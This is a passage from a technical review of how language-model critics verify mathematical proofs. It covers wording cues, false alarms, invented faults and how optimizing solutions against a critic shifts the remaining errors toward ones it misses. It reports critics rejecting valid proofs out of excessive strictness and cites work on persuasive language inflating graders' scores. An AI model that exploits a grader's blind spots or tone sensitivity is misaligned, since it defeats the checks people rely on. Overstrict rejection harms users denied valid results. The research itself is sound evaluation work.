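*Right Is Not Enough* proposes ParaStepVerifier, a method in which a critic judges each step in a separate query. Each query includes the later steps, but it instructs the critic to decide whether the current step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The method raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for finding flawed solutions from 75.9 to 83.4. The original score was weak, because a critic that rejected every solution would score about 75 on the problems with final answers.

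### Does a reference solution help?

A reference solution gives a critic much more information than the final answer does, because it shows one correct way to do the proof. The human annotators for *ProcessBench* hesitated over their verdicts when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

The benefit to models is uneven. Ospanov and colleagues had models grade the damaged olympiad proofs in Trojan-Bench twice, once with only the problem and proof, and once with a reference solution and marking scheme added. The added material raised average agreement with experts (kappa) by 0.06 when each model's grade was the majority vote of 16 gradings. The table shows the average kappa of single gradings for eight of the models.

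| Model | Problem and proof only | With reference and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The last four models did worse with more information. In the most extreme case, experts gave a proof 0 out of 7. With only the problem and proof, Kimi K2.5 gave it 0.69 on average and listed six major faults, including a basic misunderstanding in how the proof set up its graph. When it also had the reference and marking scheme, it gave the same proof 7 out of 7 every time and called the graph "a viable reformulation".

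Ospanov and colleagues think weaker graders treat the marking scheme as a list of features to look for. A scheme might award points for defining a graph and then for applying Hall's theorem, a standard result about matchings. A flawed proof can mention both in the expected order. GPT-5 Mini flagged an incorrect graph definition in one proof but still gave partial credit for later steps that depended on it. When asked to give one overall grade without a scheme, the model treated the same mistake as fatal.

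Kimi K2.5 is large by parameter count, although the researchers attribute the problem to smaller models. Gemini 3 Pro also gave an average of 5.25 points to a proof that deserved none. In its explanation, Gemini accepted later steps "despite the initial setup error".

Two features of the test limit what it shows about reference solutions. First, the models always received the reference and the marking scheme together, so their effects cannot be separated, and the examples suggest that the scheme caused much of the harm. Second, the flawed proofs are copies of the reference solutions with errors introduced, so they resemble the references far more than a typical model's attempt would. This probably makes it easier for a grader to match the two and overlook the errors.

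### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

If training on final answers encourages lucky solutions, a natural remedy is to reward the reasoning too. Mang and colleagues tried this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem, aimed at the flaws in their list. The rubrics had to work for any valid method, which should make them less likely to reward a solution just for resembling one particular proof. They then trained a 4B model to score solutions against the rubrics and used its scores as the reward for training a solver.

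Used as a critic, this scoring model reached an F1 of 0.69 for finding flawed solutions with correct answers. An untrained 4B model given only the list of flaws reached 0.55, and a PRM reached 0.38. Still, 17.6 percent of the solutions the scoring model gave full marks were flawed.

On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the team compared the new solver with one trained only on final answers. Their main measure was verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. The solver trained only on final answers scored 26.7 percent, or about 8 problems, and the new solver scored 62.6 percent, or about 19.

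With so many attempts, even a judge that is rarely wrong can inflate this measure. In the human check, Gemini accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the solver trained on answers, about 5 percent. If that solver reached the right answer to a problem 50 times, always by flawed reasoning, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, Gemini would have about a 93 percent chance of accepting at least one of those solutions. It accepted only 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the solver trained on rubrics, so such errors would tend to understate the benefit of rubrics. Mang and colleagues concede that it is less clear whether the rubrics themselves produced the gain or Gemini was simply a good teacher.

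The kinds of flaw also seem to have changed, based on Gemini's counts. Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50, and unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solver now wrote longer solutions, with more room for slips. The counts exclude flawed solutions that received full marks under the rubric, and the reward cannot discourage those.

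The human labels show a smaller change. People found flaws in 152 of 403 solutions with correct answers (38 percent) from the solver trained on answers, and in 153 of 457 (33 percent) from the solver trained on rubrics. If these samples are representative, rubric training mainly added sound solutions and left the number of flawed ones about the same.

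## Does confident or formulaic wording change a critic's verdict?

A correct final answer can sway a critic without making the earlier steps any more valid, and in principle the wording of a step can too. In the first section, a solution went from $x^2 = 3x$ to $x = 3$ and lost the root $x = 0$. The table shows five ways of wording that faulty step.

| Cue | The same faulty step |
|---|---|
| None | Dividing by $x$ gives $x = 3$. |
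| Certainty words | Dividing by $x$ undoubtedly gives $x = 3$. |
| Appeal to authority | By the standard textbook method, dividing by $x$ gives $x = 3$. |
| Layout and stock phrases of a proof | *Claim.* $x = 3$. *Proof.* Dividing both sides by $x$, we obtain $x = 3$, as required. |
| Length | We want to isolate $x$, which appears on both sides. To do so, we take each side in turn and divide it by $x$. This leaves $x = 3$. |

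A good critic would reject all five. To test whether a cue affects a real critic, researchers have to change a step's wording without changing its mathematics, then compare the two verdicts. They need to do this for both valid and flawed steps and count changes in both directions. Suppose confident wording makes a critic accept 10 flawed steps it had rejected and reject 10 it had accepted. Its catch rate stays the same even though the wording changed 20 verdicts. The critic should also judge some unchanged steps twice, because some verdicts will change by chance.

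Matched versions of a text should differ only in style. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) assigned hedged, neutral and confident tones at random, whether or not the text contained an error, and checked that the edits had not changed other features such as length. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of proof graders for MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics. A model rewrites each proof in another style and is told to keep every claim at the same level of justification and not to fix errors, since it might otherwise repair a proof while polishing it.

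Hedges are especially hard to add without changing the mathematics. "Dividing by $x$ gives $x = 3$, assuming $x$ isn't zero" sounds less certain than the same sentence without the assumption, but it also states a condition that the division requires.

### Certainty words

In *PRMBench*, PRMs did slightly better on false claims stated confidently than on plain false claims (64.2 against 61.5), while proprietary models did slightly worse.

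We can't infer the effect of confidence from either difference, because no confident step is paired with a hedged or neutral version of the same mathematics. The two categories also differ in where the first error occurs. In Song and colleagues' data, it comes at step 11.4 on average in the confident category and at step 8.0 in the plain one, and several PRMs did better on later errors. Solutions in the confident category also have fewer flawed steps (1.7 against 2.8), which affects the F1 scores. Confidence could be misleading the PRMs while these other differences offset its effect, or it could have no effect.

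*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes much closer to the matched design, but it uses factual questions instead of mathematical steps. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers. Language models then judged each version against a reference answer, replying only yes or no. The table shows how often the added words changed the verdict on GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were right and 156 wrong.

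| Judge | Added wording | Right answers: accept to reject | Right answers: reject to accept | Wrong answers: accept to reject | Wrong answers: reject to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Certain | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | Hedged | 19.4% | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Certain | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | Hedged | 3.6% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Certain | 5.0% | 0.1% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
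| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 47.3% | 0.1% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

Hedges made all three judges stricter. Certainty words did not make any of them more lenient and, if anything, led them to accept slightly fewer answers. GPT-3.5 followed the same pattern. GPT-4-turbo seems to be an exception, but its published figures contradict each other, so they are hard to use.

About 10 percent of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer, and 7 percent were "seems unlikely", which a judge could reasonably read as denying the claim. However, the wording hardly affected human judges, who correctly judged 87.3 percent of both the plain and the confident answers and 87.0 percent of the hedged ones.

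These judges are obsolete, and they were given the correct answer. A critic checking a proof without a reference has less information and might rely more on tone.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that assertive wording had a large effect on a model that was answering questions rather than acting as a critic. Qwen3.5-27B received multiple-choice questions that it reliably got right, together with a note recommending a wrong option. The assertive note read "The answer is B", and the hedged one read "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." The model's error rate was 16 points higher with the assertive note than with the hedged one when the note stood alone, and 27 points higher when a false but persuasive argument followed it.

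The assertive note contains no certainty words, so it would count as neutral in the 2024 experiment. Like the 2024 result, Ni's result therefore shows that a hedge weakens a claim, but it does not show that adding "undoubtedly" would strengthen one.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, also found that hedging makes a claim less persuasive to models. They gave 18 models of up to about 30 billion parameters false statements such as "The capital of France is London", worded in 19 ways, and then asked them about the fact. Statements expressing weak certainty ("might be London") were among the least persuasive. These models, too, were answering questions rather than checking reasoning.

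Certainty words therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the leniency that critics show towards proofs. Most steps in a proof are plain assertions, and the experiments give little sign that emphasis makes a plain assertion more believable. (A "clearly" that replaces an argument is a different problem, because the step then lacks support whatever its tone.)

Confidence may matter more when a critic can question the solver. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a weak verifier, Gemini Flash-Lite, that raised challenges but then accepted any confident-sounding reply. Without testing the verifier on hedged versions of the same replies, we can't tell whether the confident wording mattered or whether it would have accepted almost any reply.

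### Appeals to authority

Ni also varied the note's supposed author. Attributing it to the session's organiser or a named professor of the subject, rather than to another participant, raised error by about 10 points when the note stood alone and about 25 points when it came with a false argument. The two authorities had nearly the same effect. Du and colleagues also found appeals to authority among the most persuasive forms, although larger models followed false statements less often in general.

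Models differ greatly in how much claims of authority sway them. Ni cites an experiment by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Ni also cites a comparison of 14 models in which claims of expertise barely mattered. Ni's figures therefore come from an unusually deferential model.

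All these experiments tested models answering questions. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested graders of mathematics and found that deliberately persuasive language raised the scores they gave wrong solutions by up to 8 percent on average.

In ordinary proofs, an appeal to authority is usually a cited theorem or a phrase like "by a standard result". Its effect is harder to test because a citation can be a legitimate reason to accept a step. A matched test would have to compare a theorem cited by name with the same theorem stated in full without its name. If the critic accepted a misapplied theorem more often when the solution named it, the name would be influencing the verdict.

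### Layout and stock phrases

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested four open models as judges of mathematics solutions, but did not change the solutions' wording. Each model read two solutions to a problem and decided whether both, one or neither was right. The team then trained simple classifiers to predict these verdicts from surface features. Classifiers using sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, predicted 69 to 73 percent of the verdicts, and those using word choice predicted 71 to 76 percent.

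Stephan and colleagues conclude that the judges based their decisions partly on linguistic cues. They may be right, but style would somewhat predict a judge's verdicts even if the judge considered only the mathematics, because style helps identify which model wrote a solution, and some models are right more often than others. A classifier can also predict the verdicts fairly well by always guessing the judge's most common one.

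The same experiments suggest that judges favour solutions from stronger models. When only the weaker model's solution was correct, the judges were often right less than 20 percent of the time. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly, but the judge may also make the same mistake on a problem as the stronger model. Rewriting both solutions in the same style would help separate these explanations.

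In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), researchers inserted factual statements into fluent reasoning about factual questions, and nearly all the LLM judges then accepted fewer answers. The researchers conclude that fluency misleads judges into accepting answers. However, the insertions interrupted the argument as well as the prose, so the judges may have had good reason to mark the reasoning down.

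The tests in *Beyond the Answer Key* do not show whether layout affects a critic's verdict, because the unusual solutions differed in their algebra as well as their wording.

### Length

The best evidence on how wording affects PRMs comes from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Under Attack*. They had GPT-4o rewrite *ProcessBench* solutions without changing the mathematics, then compared the scores, from 0 to 1, that two PRMs gave the original and rewritten versions.

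| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, average change | Skywork-7B, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Neither lengthening nor shortening a solution raised its score on average. Individual scores varied more than these averages suggest, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08. A small change can reverse a verdict when a score is close to the threshold, but Tiwari and colleagues report changes in score, not reversed verdicts for valid and flawed steps. They also used GPT-4o to check most of the rewrites and inspected by hand only those that changed the score by more than 0.5, so nobody would have inspected a rewrite that accidentally changed the mathematics but not the PRM's score.

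The result covers only ordinary rewording, since the test did not include certainty words or appeals to authority. GPT-4o wrote every new version, so all of them were probably fluent, and the two PRMs could still prefer a fluent solution to a clumsy one.

*CoLD* (2025) treats length as a real source of bias in PRMs. It trains a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from length alone, then subtracts that amount. The two works need not conflict. In solutions that models write naturally, a longer step may also contain more explanation or more claims, so a PRM could learn to associate length with correctness. If that association depends on the added content, adding words alone would have little effect.

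In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with one from another model. The challenge contained that model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. More detailed reasoning made the models more likely to give in, even when that reasoning was wrong. But the longer challenges also contained more of an argument, so here too the effect of length is hard to separate from that of content.

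Casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" swayed the models more easily than formally worded critiques, even when the remarks gave little or no justification.

These models were defending their own answers in a conversation. When Kim and Khashabi showed them both answers at once and asked which was more accurate, a task closer to a critic's job, the models chose the challenging answer less often. Results from conversations therefore probably overstate how easily the same models would be swayed as critics.

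### When confidence is real evidence

One reply is that a critic may be right to pay attention to tone. If solvers sound more confident when they are right, confidence is evidence that a step is valid. Its strength depends on how much more often confident wording accompanies valid steps than flawed ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{confident})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{confident})} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

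Suppose that 80 percent of a solver's steps are valid, so the odds that a step is valid are 4 to 1. If the solver uses confident wording in 60 percent of its valid steps and 30 percent of its flawed ones, that wording doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and the chance that a confidently worded step is valid rises to 89 percent. If it uses confident wording equally often in valid and flawed steps, the odds don't change and the chance stays at 80 percent.

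The argument is sound, but it applies only to what the critic hasn't checked. Once a critic has found that $x$ could be zero, the solver's tone is no reason to accept the division. Tone is most useful to a critic that cannot follow the mathematics, but such a critic is usually meant to find errors the solver did not detect, and the solver has no reason to hedge about those.

A solver's confidence is also uninformative when it doesn't depend on how likely the solver is to be right. The 2024 study of hedging cites several findings that language models express too much confidence. Judges that penalise hedges could make this worse. When Llama-3-70B compared two models' answers, it chose the stronger model's answers 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent after the researchers added hedges to those answers. A developer who chose models by such comparisons would favour models that don't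 hedge.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) rewords a model's least confident answers so that they express uncertainty. This could make tone informative again, provided the confidence estimates are good.

### Removing the wording before judging

The simplest remedy is to warn the critic. The 2024 experiments on hedging tested telling judges that expressions of certainty might be deceptive and, separately, having them reason before giving a verdict. Both changes made the judges less sensitive to wording, but neither removed the effect.

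Another option is to rewrite the solution in a standard style before the critic sees it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tried this on 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points. After rewriting, the judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points and gave the exact grade to only two, so style was at most a small part of the problem for these solutions. Even the small improvement may be partly luck, since regrading the worst cases would probably correct a few of them without any rewriting.

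Rewriting can also do harm. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. In a proof, a rewriter might change "$x$ is presumably not zero" to "$x$ is not zero", which removes the solver's admission of a gap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites proofs in a partly formal style before checking them. This changes a proof's structure as well as its tone, so higher accuracy would not show that the original wording had misled the critic.

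A critic could instead solve the problem before reading the solution. Ni tested something similar on questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. Putting the model's own correct reasoning before the misleading note reduced the note's effect by 22 points, or by 16 points when the note included a false argument. But including the model's earlier reasoning also made its mistakes harder to correct. When its first answer was wrong, a note giving the right answer corrected it 80 percent of the time without that reasoning and only 23 percent of the time with it. A critic that solves the problem first could likewise keep its own wrong answer after reading a correct solution.

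## When do critics reject steps that are valid?

A critic that has solved a problem wrongly may reject a correct solution that disagrees with its own. But critics also reject valid steps when they have the mathematics right, because the steps aren't written the way they expect. For example, the table shows four valid ways to argue that $n(n+1)$ is even for every positive whole number $n$, each with a mistaken objection.

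| Kind of step | Valid argument | Mistaken objection |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual method | $\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$ is the number of handshakes among $n+1$ people, so it is a whole number. | The proof never considers odd and even $n$. |
| Skipped routine detail | Either $n$ or $n+1$ is even, so the product is even. | The proof doesn't show that one of them must be even. |
| Argument reused by analogy | If $n = 2k$, the product is $2k(n+1)$. The same argument works if $n+1$ is even. | The second case is missing. |
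| Misread notation | $n(n+1) = 2\binom{n+1}{2}$, so it is even. | $\frac{n+1}{2}$ isn't always a whole number. |

(In the last row, $\binom{n+1}{2}$ is the number of pairs that can be chosen from $n+1$ things, not a fraction.)

Earlier sections described real cases like these. Untrained models in *Beyond the Answer Key* had trouble with valid but less common algebra, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked proofs down for using unfamiliar theorems, and the cheap verifier in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* rejected two valid proofs because they reused an argument by analogy.

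### What false alarms cost

Suppose a critic rejects 3 percent of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it rejects at least one step of a sound proof with $n$ steps is

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

which is 26 percent for ten steps, 60 percent for thirty and 78 percent for fifty. To keep the figure for fifty steps below 5 percent, the critic could reject only about one valid step in a thousand.

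False alarms also make the critic's warnings less useful, especially when errors are rare. Suppose the same critic catches 60 percent of flawed steps.

| Flawed steps per 100 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 1.8 | 93% |
| 20 | 12 | 2.4 | 83% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.85 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.97 | 17% |

The critic is equally good in every row. As solvers improve and make fewer errors, more of its flags are false.

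GPT-5's results on *Hard2Verify* look reassuring partly because 42 percent of the steps in that test are flawed. The model correctly flagged 614 flawed steps and wrongly flagged 61 valid ones. At the same rates, if only 5 percent of steps were flawed, more than half of its flags would be wrong. It rejected 5.6 percent of valid steps, so if these mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one step in about 44 percent of valid ten-step proofs. The mistakes probably cluster in particular solutions, which would lower that figure.

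False complaints do further damage when a model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues tested this outside mathematics, on tasks that required text to meet certain constraints. When a model revised its answers using complaints from a judge that could not see the task, the share of constraints it met fell from 84 to 70 percent. Telling the model to revise without any complaints raised the share to 87 percent, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90 percent.

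### What strict critics object to

The best recent evidence comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They collected 888 model-written proofs of university problems, had experts mark the errors, and asked 11 models whether each proof was valid. Seven of the models are shown here:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
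| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Most of these critics are lenient, like those in earlier sections, but GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as an error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker critic, rejected only 17 valid proofs, five of them because it interpreted something differently from the experts. But it accepted 251 flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

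A proof counted as valid only if experts found no errors in it, not even small, fixable ones. GPT-5.5 was therefore rejecting proofs in which experts had found nothing to correct.

The prompt may have contributed, since it told critics to judge plausible but under-justified steps "conservatively". It also told them to accept different but valid methods, which may be why unusual methods aren't among GPT-5.5's main objections. But all the critics had the same prompt, and several accepted more than 90 percent of the valid proofs.

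Strictness led critics to reject valid proofs most often on the hardest problems. On 91 proofs for doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53 percent of the valid ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99 percent. Across the 11 models, the better proof writers on these problems rejected more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). With 11 models, the second correlation is too weak to be conclusive, but it suggests that a strong critic of proofs is more likely to go wrong by demanding too much than by getting the mathematics wrong, as the critics tested by Zhou and colleagues often did.

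Conventions cause trouble in research mathematics, where writers often leave them unstated. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a critic that rewrites each step in more detail and lists every fact the step needs. It rejected all 10 flawed proofs in a small test, but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. Two of those three divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. By definition, such a matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, as in

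$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the critic objected to the division. The experts took it for granted that matrices of the kind in the problem have positive diagonals. The third proof relied on a convention about which groups the problem meant, and the critic accepted it once Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

These objections are understandable, since a reader from another field might raise them too, and the division would be invalid for some positive semidefinite matrices. Whether they count as false alarms depends on what the reader may assume, as does the acceptable amount of detail.

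### Judging with too little information

A critic can also reject correct work because it lacks the material to check it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), GPT-5.4 received geometry problems with a proposed answer but no derivation, so it had to solve each problem itself. Its high-confidence rejections, which were of answers rather than steps, were right 78.4 percent of the time, so about a fifth of them were wrong. Yue and Qu describe this as rejecting a fifth of the correct answers, but the share of correct answers rejected also depends on how many answers were correct to begin with.

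In a separate test, GPT-5.4 did see the derivations, which mostly came from a small 7B model. It rejected 181 of 195 solutions with correct answers. People who reviewed eight of the confident rejections agreed with all eight. However, about 12 percent of GPT-5.4's rejections in this test depended on facts the text didn't specify, such as the order of points on an arc. A diagram would have settled these, so some of the rejected steps may have been valid.

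Low grades in Trojan-Bench also need careful interpretation. Ospanov and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B, without a reference solution or marking scheme, graded proofs an average of 3.4 points too low out of 7. But the model answered without reasoning first, and the proofs contained errors that another model had injected. Its grades also agreed with the correct ones no better than chance (a kappa of −0.11), so the low marks don't reflect strict but careful grading. With reasoning switched on, its average error on the handmade set was only −0.15 points.

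Other models show the same pattern when they answer without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 2.1 points too high when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and 2.8 points too low without them. A model that can't compare a proof with a known solution or work through it may be marking down whatever it can't confirm. But these grades don't show how often a model rejects valid steps, because nearly all the proofs contain errors, and a grader can be too harsh on a flawed proof by exaggerating a real fault.

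### Full marks for accepting everything

The *PRMBench* category of alternative correct solutions seems designed to measure false alarms, but every step in it is valid, so a critic that accepts everything gets a perfect score.

Some of the top scorers are not far from accepting everything. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B has the highest score among the PRMs, 99.8, but across the whole test it correctly judged only 13 percent of flawed steps. The small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 100 here and between 45 and 49 in several categories with errors, close to the 46 that a critic would get by accepting every step. The human volunteer scored 96.2, lower than both. (Skywork-7B's 93.2 is hard to reconcile with the set of results in which it rejects most valid steps.)

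Even taken at face value, the PRMs' average of 95.3 could mean that they reject valid steps in many solutions. If the score is the percentage of valid steps accepted, a critic with that score rejects 4.7 percent of them. The solutions average 14 steps, so if the critic's mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one step in about half of the solutions. If the score is an F1 for valid steps, the critic rejects about 9 percent of them, and would reject at least one step in nearly three quarters of the solutions.

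The category also doesn't show how critics handle unusual methods. Song and colleagues asked for different solutions to the same problem, but a different solution may still use a standard method.

### Invented faults

A generative critic can reject a valid step by describing an error that isn't there. A convincing description can do more harm than a low score because it may persuade a person or another model to "fix" the step, but it also gives them a specific claim to check.

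Critics of proofs face the same trade-off between catching real errors and reporting false ones as early critics of computer code did. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of programs. Its more thorough critiques found more of the real bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

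Rewarding a critic only for its verdicts does not discourage it from inventing errors. If a proof is flawed at step 9 and the critic rejects it because of an imaginary error at step 3, the verdict is still right. A test that scores only verdicts on whole proofs counts this as a success, although the critic missed the real error and rejected a valid step. In DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek addressed this by training a second model to check whether the errors described in a critique were real and justified the critic's grade. The critic's reward then depended on this check as well as on the grade.

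Kong and colleagues use a similar checker, gpt-oss-120b, to compare each critique with the experts' notes. A correct rejection earns full credit if it names all the relevant errors and no false ones, 0.75 if it finds the main error but makes limited mistakes, and 0.5 if it misses the main error or includes serious false complaints. Under this rule, GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs falls from 73.3 to 55.1, an average of 0.75 per correct rejection. Up to half of its correct rejections could therefore have had poor reasons (a score of 0.5), but the average would be the same if every one had found the main error and made limited mistakes.

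Claude Opus 4.8 averages 0.92 on the same calculation. It rejected far fewer flawed proofs, perhaps only those with obvious errors, which would be easier to describe correctly.

The checker's assessments of the critiques matched experts' 96.7 percent of the time, yet the same model caught only 38.7 percent of flawed proofs when it worked as a critic. The checker could compare each critique with an expert's notes, which is much easier than finding the error. It would have no such notes for new proofs, so the 96.7 percent figure does not apply to them.

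Sun tried checking without expert notes. The critic can call a step flawed only if it points to something specific, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it must then check whether the flaw is real or a quibble. The results don't show whether these requirements helped. The full method rejected three valid proofs, while a simpler version that judged the proof sentence by sentence rejected two.

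### Were the rejected steps really valid?

Some rejections that look like false alarms are correct, because the annotators missed an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed cases in which a critic had rejected an olympiad proof that the dataset labelled correct. For GPT-5 mini and stronger models, most of the rejections pointed to real and serious errors. Many smaller models, however, raised many unwarranted objections.

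This is a reason not to take a strong critic's false-alarm rate at face value, but the reviewers had seen the critic's argument, and a confident account of an error might have swayed them. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a better procedure. Annotators judge each proof without seeing the critic's verdict, and a second annotator independently judges 30 percent of the sample. The critic reviews each proof eight times and rejects it if any review reports an error. Because a single mistaken review can cause a false alarm, the procedure also takes a separate sample of proofs that only one review rejected.

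### Must a stricter critic raise more false alarms?

Critics reject more valid steps when they object more readily and nothing else about them changes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* points out that when a single objection is enough to reject a proof, running the critic more times can only add rejections, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

A critic that gets better at telling valid steps from flawed ones can catch more errors without rejecting more valid steps. To tell whether a higher catch rate comes from better judgment or just from rejecting more readily, researchers need to compare critics at the same false-alarm rate, ideally by varying the threshold or the number of runs and plotting a curve for each critic. Without a curve, the clearest sign of better judgment is an improvement in both rates. In the table of university proofs, GPT-5.5 does better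 than GPT-5.2 on both valid and flawed proofs, so it is the better judge. GPT-5.5 catches far more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but also rejects many more valid proofs, so these rates alone can't show which of the two judges better.

The harmonic mean, which many of these tests use, is not conclusive either, because it can rise without any improvement in judgment. Claude Opus 4.8's two rates give a harmonic mean of 54.4. If the model randomly rejected 30 percent of the proofs it now accepts, it would accept 67 percent of valid proofs and catch 57 percent of flawed ones, and the harmonic mean would rise to about 61.

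Kong and colleagues show both kinds of change in a critic they trained. They added one component at a time and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Change, in order | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for correct reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert labels, mostly on flawed proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
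| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight reviews, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The extra expert labels mainly made the critic more likely to reject proofs. The share of flawed proofs it caught rose by 7.7 points, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell by 9.3 points. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs more than reversed the drop in acceptances, though it lowered the share of flawed proofs caught by 2.8 points. The resulting critic was still better than the original on both measures. A repaired proof resembles the flawed one it came from, so a critic trained on both may have to learn what makes one valid and the other flawed. With only 94 test proofs, gaps of two or three points mean little, but the improvement over the original model is much larger.

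Requiring all eight reviews to accept a proof raised the share of valid proofs rejected only from 18.6 percent to 20.6 percent. If the reviews had made independent mistakes, the share would have risen to 81 percent. The critic must have rejected largely the same valid proofs every time, so a majority vote would not have removed many of these false alarms.

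## What happens when solutions are optimized to satisfy a critic?

Keeping or rewarding the solutions that a critic accepts filters out errors the critic can detect, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones it misses. This happens even if nobody intends it and the solver has no information about the critic.

### How selection changes the mix of errors

Suppose each flawed solution contains one error, errors of type $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the total, and the critic misses them at rate $m_i$. Among the errors that the critic accepts, the share of type $i$ is

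$$\frac{p_i m_i}{\sum_j p_j m_j}$$

In an invented example, 90 percent of a solver's errors are miscalculations and 10 percent are unproved claims. The critic misses 5 percent of the miscalculations and 60 percent of the unproved claims. Out of 1,000 flawed solutions, it accepts 45 with a miscalculation and 60 with an unproved claim, so unproved claims make up 57 percent of the errors in the accepted solutions.

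Suppose the developers train the solver on the accepted solutions, and it then makes errors in the same proportions. After the critic filters this second batch, unproved claims make up 94 percent of the remaining errors. The last column shows how many errors the critic would catch in each mix.

| | Miscalculations | Unproved claims | Catch rate on this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 90% | 10% | 89.5% |
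| After one round | 43% | 57% | 63.6% |
| After two rounds | 6% | 94% | 43.2% |

The critic is the same in every row, but its catch rate falls by more than half. A catch rate measured before training can therefore be much too high an estimate of the rate afterwards.

Selection can still make the solver more reliable. If 20 percent of the original solutions were flawed and the critic accepted every sound one, only 2.6 percent of the accepted solutions would be flawed after one round. However, the critic is worse at finding the errors that remain.

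After $t$ rounds, the share of type $i$ is proportional to $p_i m_i^t$. The initial frequency $p_i$ matters a good deal in early rounds, but the type with the highest miss rate $m_i$ eventually dominates, however rare it was at the start.

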